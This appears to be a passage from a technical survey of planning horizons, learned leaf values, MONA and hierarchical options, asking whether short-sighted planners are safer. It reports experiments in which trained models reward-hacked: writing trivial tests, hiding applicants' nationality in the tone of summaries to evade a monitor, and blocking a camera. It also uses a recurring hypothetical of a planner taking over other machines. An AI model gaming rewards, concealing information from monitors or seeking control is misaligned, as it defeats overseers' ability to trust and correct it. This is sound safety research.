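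A rollout includes late consequences of the planner's actions, but only those that would follow if the fixed policy chose every action after the search ended. A long enough rollout would include the water pollution caused by the factory controller. It wouldn't include the later gains from a takeover if the simulated policy went back to its job at that point.

*The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Hatch and Boots, 2021) shows that leaf values can account for the far future without machine learning. A route planner that searches backwards from a goal produces a tree of positions, each with its remaining distance to the goal. Engineers usually keep only one route from this tree. Hatch and Boots instead keep the tree, connect the end of each short simulation to nearby points on it, and use the shortest remaining distance as the leaf value. If the robot is pushed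 off course, it can use another part of the tree without running the route planner again.

Training can build a long horizon out of short searches when the leaf values are learned. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) start with a leaf value of zero and solve many planning problems T steps deep. They train a neural network on the resulting costs, use it as the leaf value for the next round, and repeat. Apart from fitting errors, each round adds T steps to the horizon the network covers. A pendulum experiment used ten-step searches and 1,000 rounds, which amounts to 10,000 steps. Limiting search depth during training therefore doesn't limit the horizon of the learned values.

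The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth first. With the learned leaf value, the total cost was 4.57 when the controller searched one step ahead, 4.50 at ten steps and 4.41 at twenty, so searching twenty steps instead of one reduced the cost by less than 4 per cent.

Jordana and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to move between two points with a thin rod in the way. Its search covered half a second. Without a leaf value, the arm repeatedly moved to pass under the rod and got stuck. With a learned leaf value, it went over the rod and reached the target. At first it accumulated penalties faster than the stuck controller, because the detour took more speed and effort. The leaf value thus led the planner to take a loss now for a gain after its search had ended, a trade that a short horizon should rule out.

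The benefit depended on training, however. When the researchers turned the rod to an angle the network hadn't met in training, the arm could no longer reliably find its way round, although the hard limits in the search still kept it safe. A leaf value extends foresight only to situations that it scores sensibly. This may offer some protection against schemes unlike anything in a system's training, but that protection is unreliable because networks often generalise in ways their designers didn't expect.

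A learned leaf value also reflects the goal it was trained for. If the operator gives a robot a new task, the search optimizes for the new task, but the leaf value still scores states by the old one. *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (Morita, Yamamori and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by making the target an input to the value network, so that the operator can change it while the robot is running.

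### The truck that looks 0.2 seconds ahead

Hamze and colleagues compared several kinds of leaf value in the same controller, which drove a heavy truck on a simulated three-lane highway. The surrounding vehicles reacted to the truck, and the controller received noisy measurements of their positions and speeds. Every 0.2 seconds it chose an acceleration and whether to change lanes. The cost function penalised straying from 25 metres per second, harsh acceleration, lane changes, driving in the left lanes and leaving too small a gap, with a huge penalty for a collision.

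The researchers tested search depths of one to five steps (0.2 to 1 second). For the leaf value, they used zero, a rollout of 10 or 20 steps under a simple driving policy, or the output of a neural network trained beforehand on the controller's own costs with γ = 0.98. They ran each combination for 100 episodes of up to five minutes. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision, followed by the average cost per step.

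| Depth | No leaf value | 10-step rollout | 20-step rollout | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86%, 234,519 | 39%, 65,159 | 43%, 65,150 | 0%, 1,475 |
| 2 | 0%, 1,769 | 0%, 1,072 | 3%, 5,851 | 0%, 585 |
| 3 | 0%, 830 | 1%, 3,261 | 4%, 6,395 | 0%, 329 |
| 4 | 0%, 1,259 | 2%, 3,978 | 4%, 5,129 | 0%, 979 |
| 5 | 0%, 754 | 1%, 2,499 | 2%, 2,390 | 1%, 1,872 |

The effect is clearest at depth 1. Without a leaf value, the truck kept to 25 metres per second until it hit something, because a one-step search doesn't reach the consequences of failing to brake. The learned leaf value heavily penalised being close behind a slow vehicle, and the collisions disappeared. A search of 0.2 seconds was enough because the network's estimate covered almost all of the later consequences. At γ = 0.98 the effective horizon is 50 steps, or 10 seconds, and 94 per cent of the total discount weight falls after the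 third step.

Hamze and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which a three-step search with the learned value had an average cost of 329 and a five-step search without it had an average cost of 754. This is weaker evidence because the cost varied so much between episodes. The standard deviation was 1,488 for the first controller and 2,019 for the second, several times the average, so a few bad episodes dominate the results. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, which could plausibly be due to chance.

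When the researchers removed the measurement noise, the order reversed. The three-step search with the learned value had a cost of 1,015 and crashed once, while the five-step search without it had a cost of 448 and never crashed. Hamze and colleagues attribute the learned controller's better result under noise to the wider safety distances it keeps when its predictions are uncertain. But its cost without noise was 257 at depth 2, 1,015 at depth 3 and 300 at depth 4, which looks more like the effect of rare bad episodes than of depth.

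At depth 5, the learned value did worse than no leaf value in both tests. Its cost was 1,872 under noise (one collision) and 2,178 without noise (two collisions). Predictions of other traffic get worse further ahead, since they assume that vehicles keep their lanes and accelerate steadily. The search without a leaf value relied on the same predictions, but the learned value may suffer more from their errors because the network has to score a predicted traffic situation that is partly wrong.

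The rollouts reduced collisions at depth 1 but did badly overall, and the 20-step version crashed more often than the 10-step one at every depth. The simulated vehicles in a rollout never change lanes, so none cut in front of the truck. This makes the estimates too optimistic, and simulating for longer adds to the error. A leaf value from a longer rollout can therefore be worse than one from a shorter rollout, much as a longer search can be worse when the planner's model is poor.

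Without any search, the network had no collisions and a cost of 551, which was lower than the cost of every controller without a leaf value and of the controller with the learned leaf value at every depth except 3. The network drove more cautiously, at 20.8 metres per second against about 22.6 for most of the controllers without a leaf value, and this made the searches that relied on it more cautious too, at an average of about 21. The learned leaf value didn't save computing time either. The three-step search with it took 92 milliseconds per decision, because the network had to score every possible end state, while the five-step search without it took 17.5.

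The training horizon also had to be chosen carefully. Hamze and colleagues first set γ to 0.995, an effective horizon of 40 seconds, and got policies that avoided collisions by slowing almost to a standstill. At 0.95 and 0.90, training was unstable, and none of the resulting networks passed the final check of 500 episodes. Whether the truck drove at all therefore depended on γ, even though the search itself doesn't use it. The study used one trained network in one simulated road layout, and 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. Only the result at depth 1 is large enough that these limitations don't matter.

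### Programs that hardly search

In chess, a good enough evaluator can replace most of the search. Bertsekas cites a grandmaster-level program by Ruoss and colleagues that looks only one step ahead and scores the resulting positions with a 270-million-parameter neural network. Games between strong players last dozens of moves, so nearly all of the program's foresight must come from the network. AlphaZero, by contrast, relies on a long search. Its network can also choose moves by itself, but Bertsekas reports that these are too inaccurate to use directly and that the full program plays much better. Both examples fit the error bound, in which more accurate leaf values require less search depth.

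Researchers have also removed search from MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules. In tests reported in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), simple and shallow planning worked as well as deeper or more complex planning in most environments. Search mattered mainly during training, where it gave the network better moves to imitate and more informative games to learn from. After training, search helped strongly in only two environments, Go on a small 9×9 board and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upwards.

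These results have two possible explanations. The tasks may not need much foresight, and the 2020 study suggests that many popular test environments don't demand sophisticated reasoning. Or the trained network may already contain the foresight that a deeper search would add. Removing the search can't distinguish between the two. A later section covers what happens inside such networks.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) weakens the case that MuZero's skill comes from its search. Normally a learned policy guides the search towards promising moves. Without this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. In Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, it did much worse than search with the true model. One suggested reason is that the learned policy keeps the search away from moves for which the model is inaccurate.

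Short searches with learned leaf values are now an established design in robot control. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, which learns a model, a policy and a value function together and uses the learned value at the leaves of a receding-horizon search. It plans one step ahead early in training and gradually lengthens the search, because errors in the new model would otherwise dominate the plans. Its successor, *TD-MPC2* (2023), defines its objective as the discounted sum of rewards over an infinite horizon and uses the learned value for everything after the short search, so the horizon of the objective is set separately from the depth of the search.

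Later work has kept this arrangement and focused on improving the leaf values. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes PL-MPC, a controller in the same family. The design it builds on trains several value networks and scores each leaf by averaging the estimates of two picked at random. PL-MPC lowers that score where the networks disagree, because disagreement suggests that training covered the situation poorly. This should make the search less likely to pick leaves whose values are overestimated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same interplay in MuZero, where search produces better training targets and training in turn improves later searches.

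## Can the leaf values themselves be kept short-sighted?

A depth limit restricts a planner's foresight only if its leaf values are also restricted. Designers can leave the leaf values out, train them on only the next few steps, write them by hand, or have a person or another model judge where a plan is heading. These options differ in their drawbacks, where their knowledge of the far future comes from, and who can check it.

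The simplest option is to leave out the leaf values. The planner then has no information about what happens after step H, so H is the only thing to check. But performance suffers, as in the earlier examples of the unstable machine whose error doubled and the truck that crashed in 86 per cent of its episodes. A deeper search can fix this, but it takes more computing time at every decision.

### Training a value function on the next few steps

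A value function normally learns from its own estimate for the next state. That estimate already includes later rewards, so each round of training carries distant rewards further back, until the function covers the whole future. Machine-learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning. The *fixed-horizon* version breaks the loop by training M separate functions, each of which learns only from the one below it:

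$$V_0(s) = 0, \qquad V_m(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + V_{m-1}(s') \,\big]$$

V_M leaves out any reward more than M steps away, so a search of H steps with an accurate V_M at its leaves counts only rewards within H + M steps. With H = 1, the delivery robot goes to the locker if its leaf value covers two more steps and to the door if it covers four. In the takeover example, a planner with H = 10 and M = 40 behaves like the one with H = 50, which never starts the takeover.

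The method limits foresight mainly through training, so anyone with the training code can check M, but the numbers the network produces are no easier to interpret than before. The designer has to train M functions instead of one, usually as M outputs of a single network, and the planner still has the usual faults of a cut-off, including endless postponement. The method also helps little when rewards come late. If a chess program's only reward is for winning, V_M is zero for almost every position until the last M moves.

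### Formulas that engineers can read

A hand-written leaf value reflects its author's knowledge of the far future, and any engineer can read it. For example, an engineer can confirm on paper that the terminal cost of 5x² that stabilised the unstable machine meets Bertsekas's stability condition.

A safe set only lists the states in which a plan may end, like the permitted range that kept the unstable machine within its limits. It doesn't rank those states, so it contains even less information about the far future. A planner with a safe set and no other leaf value has no more reason to take over machines than one with no leaf value. But a safe set can prevent late harm. If every plan of the factory controller must end with no new waste in the ground, the controller stops dumping even at H = 1. To set that rule, someone has to know beforehand that the waste can harm the drinking water.

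A readable formula can still bring back the behaviour the short horizon was meant to prevent. Suppose the takeover adds one machine per step, and an engineer who wants the system to end each plan well equipped adds a leaf value of 2 points for every machine it controls. A planner with H = 10 now scores 20 for ten steps of takeover and 10 for ten steps of work, so it starts the takeover. Any formula that adds points for money, computing power or access can cause the same problem if it adds enough of them. But a reviewer can find the offending term by reading the formula, which nobody can do with a trained network.

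### Why a perfect judge would change nothing

Nobody can write a formula for whether a business plan or a piece of software is good, so for such tasks a person or a trusted model can judge each action instead. The ideal judge would seem to give every action the same value that a far-sighted agent with the right goals would give it.

An argument from AI safety forums shows why a short horizon adds no safety when the leaf values are exact long-run values. A planner that looks one step ahead then acts just like the far-sighted agent, because exact leaf values make search depth irrelevant. The planner is therefore safe only if the far-sighted agent would be, and in that case the short horizon wasn't needed. Any safety gain must come from approximate values that people trust more than the far-sighted agent's own calculation.

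There is some reason to think such approximations exist. A value function adds up rewards over a long time, so it also adds up their errors. At γ = 0.99, a reward that is wrong by 0.1 at every step can make a value wrong by 10 points. An agent that maximises this value will also seek out states where the reward is too high. In the takeover example, suppose the reward of 3 points a step after the takeover comes from a faulty sensor, and the true reward is zero. The value function is then higher for the takeover because of an error about states that the agent won't reach for 50 steps. Someone judging only the first move can reject it just by knowing that nobody asked the system to take control of other machines.

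### MONA: optimise one step, approve for the long run

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turn this idea into a reinforcement learning method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later get reward from the false readings.

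In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. MONA replaces the value of the future with a judgement:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big] \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a model trained on human ratings, a hand-written rule or a prediction market. The estimate must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

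The training procedure cuts each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then applies a standard algorithm. Each step counts as a complete episode, so MONA deliberately treats a cutoff as a real ending, which Pardo and colleagues had warned against.

The main theorem concerns *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if its action can affect that quantity and, through it, the score the agent maximises. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. Each state produces a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those and the state its action directly affects, but no later states or rewards.

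Under the theorem, the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem also describes what the training rewards, which may differ from what a trained network does. Farquhar and colleagues say that even with perfect optimisation, MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent won't hack over several steps, since it might make the preparations for a hack by accident.

Two further results in the paper make the forum argument precise. If the approval equals the value of the best policy, MONA produces an optimal policy for the whole task. If the approval equals the value of acting like a particular expert, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state, because it chooses the best single action before the expert takes over. Unlike imitation, MONA can therefore outperform the person whose judgement guides it.

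### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparison, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

In the programming test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a problem in plain English, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model, kept fixed during training, scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The code earned reward according to the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

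After about 500 training steps, the model given ordinary training learned to write one trivial test ten times and then write code that passed only that test. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later, its code mostly returned a constant. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that it never saw in training. The results come from ten training runs per method.

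The loan test was for hidden messages. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer (Welsh applicants should get the loan and English applicants shouldn't), while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.4.

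The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the income was $61,468 and the expenses $61,113, its summary for a Welsh applicant called the debt-to-income ratio "very low", while its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant warned of "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality on an application while keeping everything else the same, including the correct answer, sharply reduced this model's score. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the change. Each method had five training runs.

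The monitor mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model given ordinary training still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third setting is a four-by-four grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and score twice. The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that training takes into account. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't hack, and with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to it,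 the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it still hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. In a variant where the agent had to use up to three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes, which a developer usually won't know.

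The clearest numbers come from a version with a neural network, in results that Google DeepMind released and Heath (2026) re-analysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it hacked in 0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. MONA also removed the behaviour from a network that hacked every time at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

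### Approval that depends on outcomes

Because the overseer's predictions may be poor, a developer might prefer to base the approval on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test. They passed each summary to a model that training left unchanged, let it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The hacking came back: the model being trained learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants, and the unchanged model's decisions reflected this. In the terms of the previous section, this approval was a rollout, so it included whatever the simulated policy would do with the agent's preparations.

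Waiting until the end of a run and then approving each step separately has the same weakness. If the agent has fooled the overseer by then, the overseer will approve all the steps that led there.

The researchers arrange the possible kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can't use plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
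| Predicts how useful the action is, assuming that the agent carries on | The agent may mislead the overseer about the action |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee that a hack will pay, and their price will reward it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
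| Watches the real outcome | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments with language models used the kind of approval in the second row. This approval reflects the far future only through the overseer's predictions, so people can question the overseer about a judgement before the agent learns from it. The agent can also explain its action to the overseer, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead. However, the overseer must judge an action without seeing its results. For example, an overseer who can't tell whether an email was a good idea can give it no reward and wait for the reply under ordinary training, but must decide when the agent sends it under MONA.

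### Approval in the leaf position

The likeness to a leaf value is clearest when MONA optimises more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the objective for a horizon set by a number M:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1}) \Big]$$

This is almost the formula for a planner with a leaf value, with the approval in the leaf value's place.

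A planner adds the leaf value every time it chooses an action, so changing H or the leaf value changes its next decision. MONA uses approval only to train a network, which then acts without the approval and without any search that could be cut short. The horizon in the formula applies to the training, and the network might still reason further ahead, as a later section discusses. Most learned leaf values come from observed outcomes, but the kind of approval that the researchers recommend excludes those outcomes.

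For horizons longer than one step, even the training limit restricts foresight less strictly than the formula suggests, because the agent's later actions affect the rewards inside the window, and rewards beyond the window shape those actions. More foresight also doesn't always bring more reward. The researchers give a small decision problem in which an agent that optimises one step collects 91 points, and an agent that optimises two steps loses 91.

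### What MONA leaves open

The researchers say the main limit is that "MONA does not help when reward hacking only uses a single step." In the programming test, a model could write thorough tests and then write code that simply listed the expected answers. This happened in some runs, and the penalty for long code was meant to prevent it. Telling users what they want to hear is also a single-step hack. The researchers argue that such hacks are easier to detect, provided that each step is small enough for people to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage, which could mean very small steps for a very capable system.

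Performance may also fall. According to the MONA paper, the method earns less measured reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". It probably could not have found AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, because the move looked like a blunder to top players and an overseer would not have approved of it. The paper calls MONA "probably unnecessary" for current systems and recommends closer monitoring first. That advice dates from January 2025 and rested on the judgement that developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

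Developers who can see the hacking can patch it, but those who can't see it have no obvious reason to accept a lower score. They might notice the benefit indirectly, for example if code from an agent trained with MONA caused fewer faults after release, but the experiments haven't tested this.

The programming result may also depend on the overseer's preferences. Filan (2025), who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, pointed out that an overseer that scored tests only for correctness would reward trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, so MONA would have no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the model that scored the tests probably also favoured better coverage, and said that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. But he noted that both methods used the same scoring and only ordinary training produced the hack, and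 that a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd. The comparison does show that ordinary training caused the hack by rewarding easy tests through the later coding score, but how well MONA performs without that pressure depends on the model's habits and the overseer's preferences.

Another objection, which Filan attributes to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that far-sighted approval can reward long-term manipulation. Suppose an AI is writing a book. An overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue, and approves because it will sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Although training optimises only one step, it then rewards the first step of a long plan, because the overseer's mistaken forecast has the same effect as a mistaken value function.

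Overseers in practice will usually be trained models, so Heath tested that case in the camera grid. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. His classifiers were also trained on examples of the hack, so the approval directly penalised it, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

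## How do long-lasting actions stretch a limit counted in steps?

Without a leaf value, a planner looks only H steps ahead, but the planning procedure doesn't fix how long each step lasts. If one of the planner's actions is "drive to the next city", a search five actions deep can cover a week.

### Actions that run until they are finished

The standard definition of such actions comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call them *options*, and an option has three parts:

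- an initiation set, which lists the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which chooses the agent's actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of the option ending in each state it reaches

An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action, which this section calls a *primitive step*, is an option that always lasts one step, so a planner can choose between primitive steps and longer options.

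The definition sets no upper limit on an option's length. Running options in sequence makes a new, longer option, and an option can also choose among other options. An option's length can also vary from one run to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists learned durations and outside events among the ways an option may end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that an agent choosing among options may therefore make its decisions at irregular intervals.

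To search over options, a planner needs a model of what each one leads to. The model contains the discounted reward r(s,o) that the agent should expect while option o runs from state s. It also contains a number for every state s′ in which the option might end:

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

This number combines how likely the ending is with how long it takes. The Bellman equation then works with options in place of actions:

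$$V(s) = \max_o \Big[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, V(s') \,\Big]$$

The model already includes γ, so V(s′) is not multiplied by it again. Each level of the search jumps from the start of an option to its end without examining the steps in between.

Sutton and colleagues tried this in a simulated building with four rooms. An agent could move one cell at a time, or use options that took it from anywhere in a room to one of the room's two doorways. They started with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then applied the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each round extends the search by one level. With single moves, two rounds gave positive values only to cells within two moves of the goal. With the doorway options, two rounds were enough to find the best route to the goal from every cell.

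In that test the goal was a doorway. When the researchers moved it to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could no longer reach it reliably, so the planner needed single moves too. Even so, four rounds gave nearly correct values everywhere.

### Five seconds or five hours

A planner with H = 5 and no leaf value looks five seconds ahead if each of its actions lasts one second. If its designer gives it options that each last an hour, it looks five hours ahead, or 18,000 primitive steps, but its settings still show H = 5.

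A discount factor that depends on duration, as in the model above, does respond to the change. With γ = 0.999 per second, a reward five seconds away keeps 99.5 per cent of its weight. A reward five hours away keeps 0.999^18,000 of its weight, or about 0.000000015, so it would have to be about 66 million times larger than an immediate reward to outweigh it.

When all options last equally long, the number of decisions is the horizon divided by the length of an option, as in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A planner limited to H decisions therefore covers H times that length. When options vary in length, the distance covered by H decisions depends on which options the plan uses.

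In the takeover example from earlier sections, a planner with H = 50 primitive steps never gave up 50 steps of work, at 1 point each, to earn R points a step afterwards. Now suppose it chooses between two options that last 50 steps each, "work" and "take over", and looks two options, or 100 steps, ahead. Working twice earns 100 points, and taking over and then working earns 50R, so it takes over if R is more than 2.

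| Limit on the planner | Takes over if |
|---|---|
| H = 50 primitive steps | never |
| H = 2 options | R is above 2 |
| γ = 0.9 per primitive step, no cut-off | R is above about 194 |
| γ = 0.9 per option, no cut-off | R is above about 1.1 |

Counting options also distorts ordinary choices, because a longer option has more time to collect reward. Suppose one option earns 1 point a step for 100 steps and another earns 5 points a step for 10 steps. A planner that looks one option ahead, without discounting, chooses the first because it earns 100 points in total and the second earns 50, even though repeating the second for 100 steps would earn 500.

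### Discounting has the same weakness if it counts decisions

The last row of the table applies γ once per option, however long the option lasts. One practical reason to do this, given in *Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019), is that options discounted at every step don't make an agent more far-sighted. An option that takes 100 steps is discounted by γ^100 when it ends, so with a low γ the agent hardly takes its outcome into account.

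One method replaces the single discount factor with three. The first applies per step to rewards the agent collects while an option (a long-lasting action) runs. The second applies per step to whatever follows the option, and the designer can set it at or near 1. The third applies once per decision. If the second is 1, a longer option no longer reduces the weight of what follows, and the horizon grows in proportion to option length.

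The change can also make learning more reliable. Options take a varying number of steps, so under ordinary discounting the weight on their outcomes also varies, which adds noise to the estimates. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that can shrink as the second discount factor approaches 1, if the option tends to end in states of similar value. However, the change introduces bias, because the agent is now solving a somewhat different problem.

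In the five-hour example, if 0.999 is applied per decision, a reward five options away keeps 99.5 per cent of its weight, the same as when it was five seconds away. The effective horizon is still 1,000 decisions, but they now take 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks, instead of about 17 minutes. The delivery robot's choice can change for the same reason. When γ was applied per move, the robot went to the nearby locker if γ was below about 0.58. If "go to the locker" and "go to the door" are two options and γ applies once to each, both rewards get the same weight, and the robot goes to the door however low γ is.

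With a per-decision discount, γ can also no longer be interpreted as the chance that a process survives the next step, because a machine that might break down at any moment is more likely to do so during a one-hour option than during a one-second one.

### One decision held for several steps

Control engineers plan further ahead with a fixed number of decisions by *move blocking*, which holds the control constant for several steps. In *On shrinking horizon move-blocking predictive control* (2018), a controller that holds each setting for up to L steps has to choose only k/L settings, rounded up, when k steps remain. With 100 steps left and L = 10, it chooses 10 settings. The method in *Robust Maneuver Planning With Scalable Prediction Horizons* (2024) chooses the blocks so that the number of free settings stays under a fixed maximum however long the horizon is.

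The unstable machine from earlier (x′ = 2x + u), whose error doubled at H = 1, shows how much this can achieve. Suppose its controller still makes one decision but assumes that it will hold the correction for three steps. It then minimises

$$x^2 + (2x+u)^2 + (4x+3u)^2 + 3u^2$$

which gives u = −1.08x. The next error is 0.92x, so the machine slowly settles if the controller replans at every step. A controller that makes a single decision can thus be stable or unstable, depending on how long it assumes the decision will last.

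Blocking can also leave a controller with less foresight than its window suggests. *Model predictive control with dynamic move blocking* (2023) describes a method that saves computation by reusing moves from the previous plan. If the controller reuses all of them and chooses only the final move, it makes that choice with no later steps to consider, even when the window is long. According to the paper, the system may then become unstable.

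Move blocking makes the horizon easier to check because the controller still simulates every primitive step, and an engineer can count them. Many newer planners skip the steps in between.

### World models that jump

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what an agent's actions will lead to, and a planner can search with it in place of hand-written equations. When the model predicts far ahead one step at a time, small errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Several designs from 2026 avoid both problems by predicting many steps at once.

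*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, which plans at two levels. A network compresses a run of primitive actions into a short list of numbers called a macro-action. The upper level searches for a sequence of macro-actions that ends near the goal. The first state it predicts in that sequence becomes a subgoal for the lower level, which searches over primitive actions. Both levels replan as new images arrive. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower-level model needs up to 16 steps and the upper-level model needs one. The lower-level model was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, and the upper-level model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

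In tests on a real robot arm, HWM had to pick up an object and put it elsewhere, given only a picture of the result. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with a cup and 60 per cent with a box, while the same lower-level model without the upper level never succeeded. To move the object, the arm must first take actions that leave it further from the pictured goal, and the single-level planner didn't choose them. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, HWM succeeded in 89 per cent of trials and the single-level planner in 84 per cent when the goal was 25 steps away. At 75 steps, HWM succeeded in 61 per cent and the single-level planner in 17 per cent.

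*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four levels. In its main experiments, a step at each level lasts twice as long as a step at the level below, and each level's horizon, H, is a number of its own steps. With H = 5 at every level, the horizons of a three-level system would be 5, 10 and 20 of the lowest level's steps. On a simulated task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, success rose from 18 per cent with one level to 39 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three, then fell to 63 per cent with four.

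Part of the benefit could come from the upper levels' simpler description of the world, which keeps the robot's position but not the pose of its legs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the lowest level plan alone while measuring its distance to the goal using the upper levels' description. In the three-level system, this reached at most 22 per cent, so most of the gain needed planning at several time scales. But three levels did badly on the block-pushing task, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to supply enough training data.

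The third design plans over whole policies. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) starts with a collection of trained policies, such as "go to this position". Given a state, a policy and a discount factor γ, its model predicts where the agent would end up if it followed the policy with a chance 1 − γ of stopping at each step. A plan is a sequence of policies with a probability of switching from each to the next at every step. If the switching probability is 1, every policy lasts one step and the method becomes ordinary model predictive control.

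In their experiments, the policies in a plan had effective horizons of 50 to 100 steps. On long tasks, planning this way improved success by about 200 per cent over planning with single actions, averaged across policies and tasks. In the hardest block-stacking task, with four cubes, the strongest set of policies succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts without planning and 67 per cent with it. The gains depended on what the policies could already do. In the largest maze, three of the five sets of policies never reached the goal without planning, and planning raised their success to 3 per cent at most.

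A depth limit may be hardest to rely on when someone else can extend the planner. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) describes an earlier system, Hi-LeWM, that adds macro-actions on top of a world model whose lower level stays frozen. A user can therefore take a planner released with a short, tested horizon and lengthen its reach by training a new layer above it, without changing any part that the developer tested.

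### "Horizon reduction" can mean looking further

In reinforcement learning, *horizon reduction* means shortening the chain of updates or decisions between an agent and a distant goal, which is nearly the opposite of making the agent short-sighted. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), which deals with learning from recorded data, distinguishes two horizons. The value horizon is the chain of updates that carries a distant reward back to the current state, and the policy horizon is the chain of decisions that leads to the goal. Covering 50 steps of rewards in each update shortens the value horizon, so a reward 1,000 steps away needs 20 updates instead of 1,000. Splitting the policy into a part that sets subgoals and a part that reaches them shortens the policy horizon.

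Both techniques make a distant reward easier to learn from. An agent with a "reduced horizon" in this sense may account for the far future better than before, so finding the phrase in a system's documentation is not evidence that the system is short-sighted.

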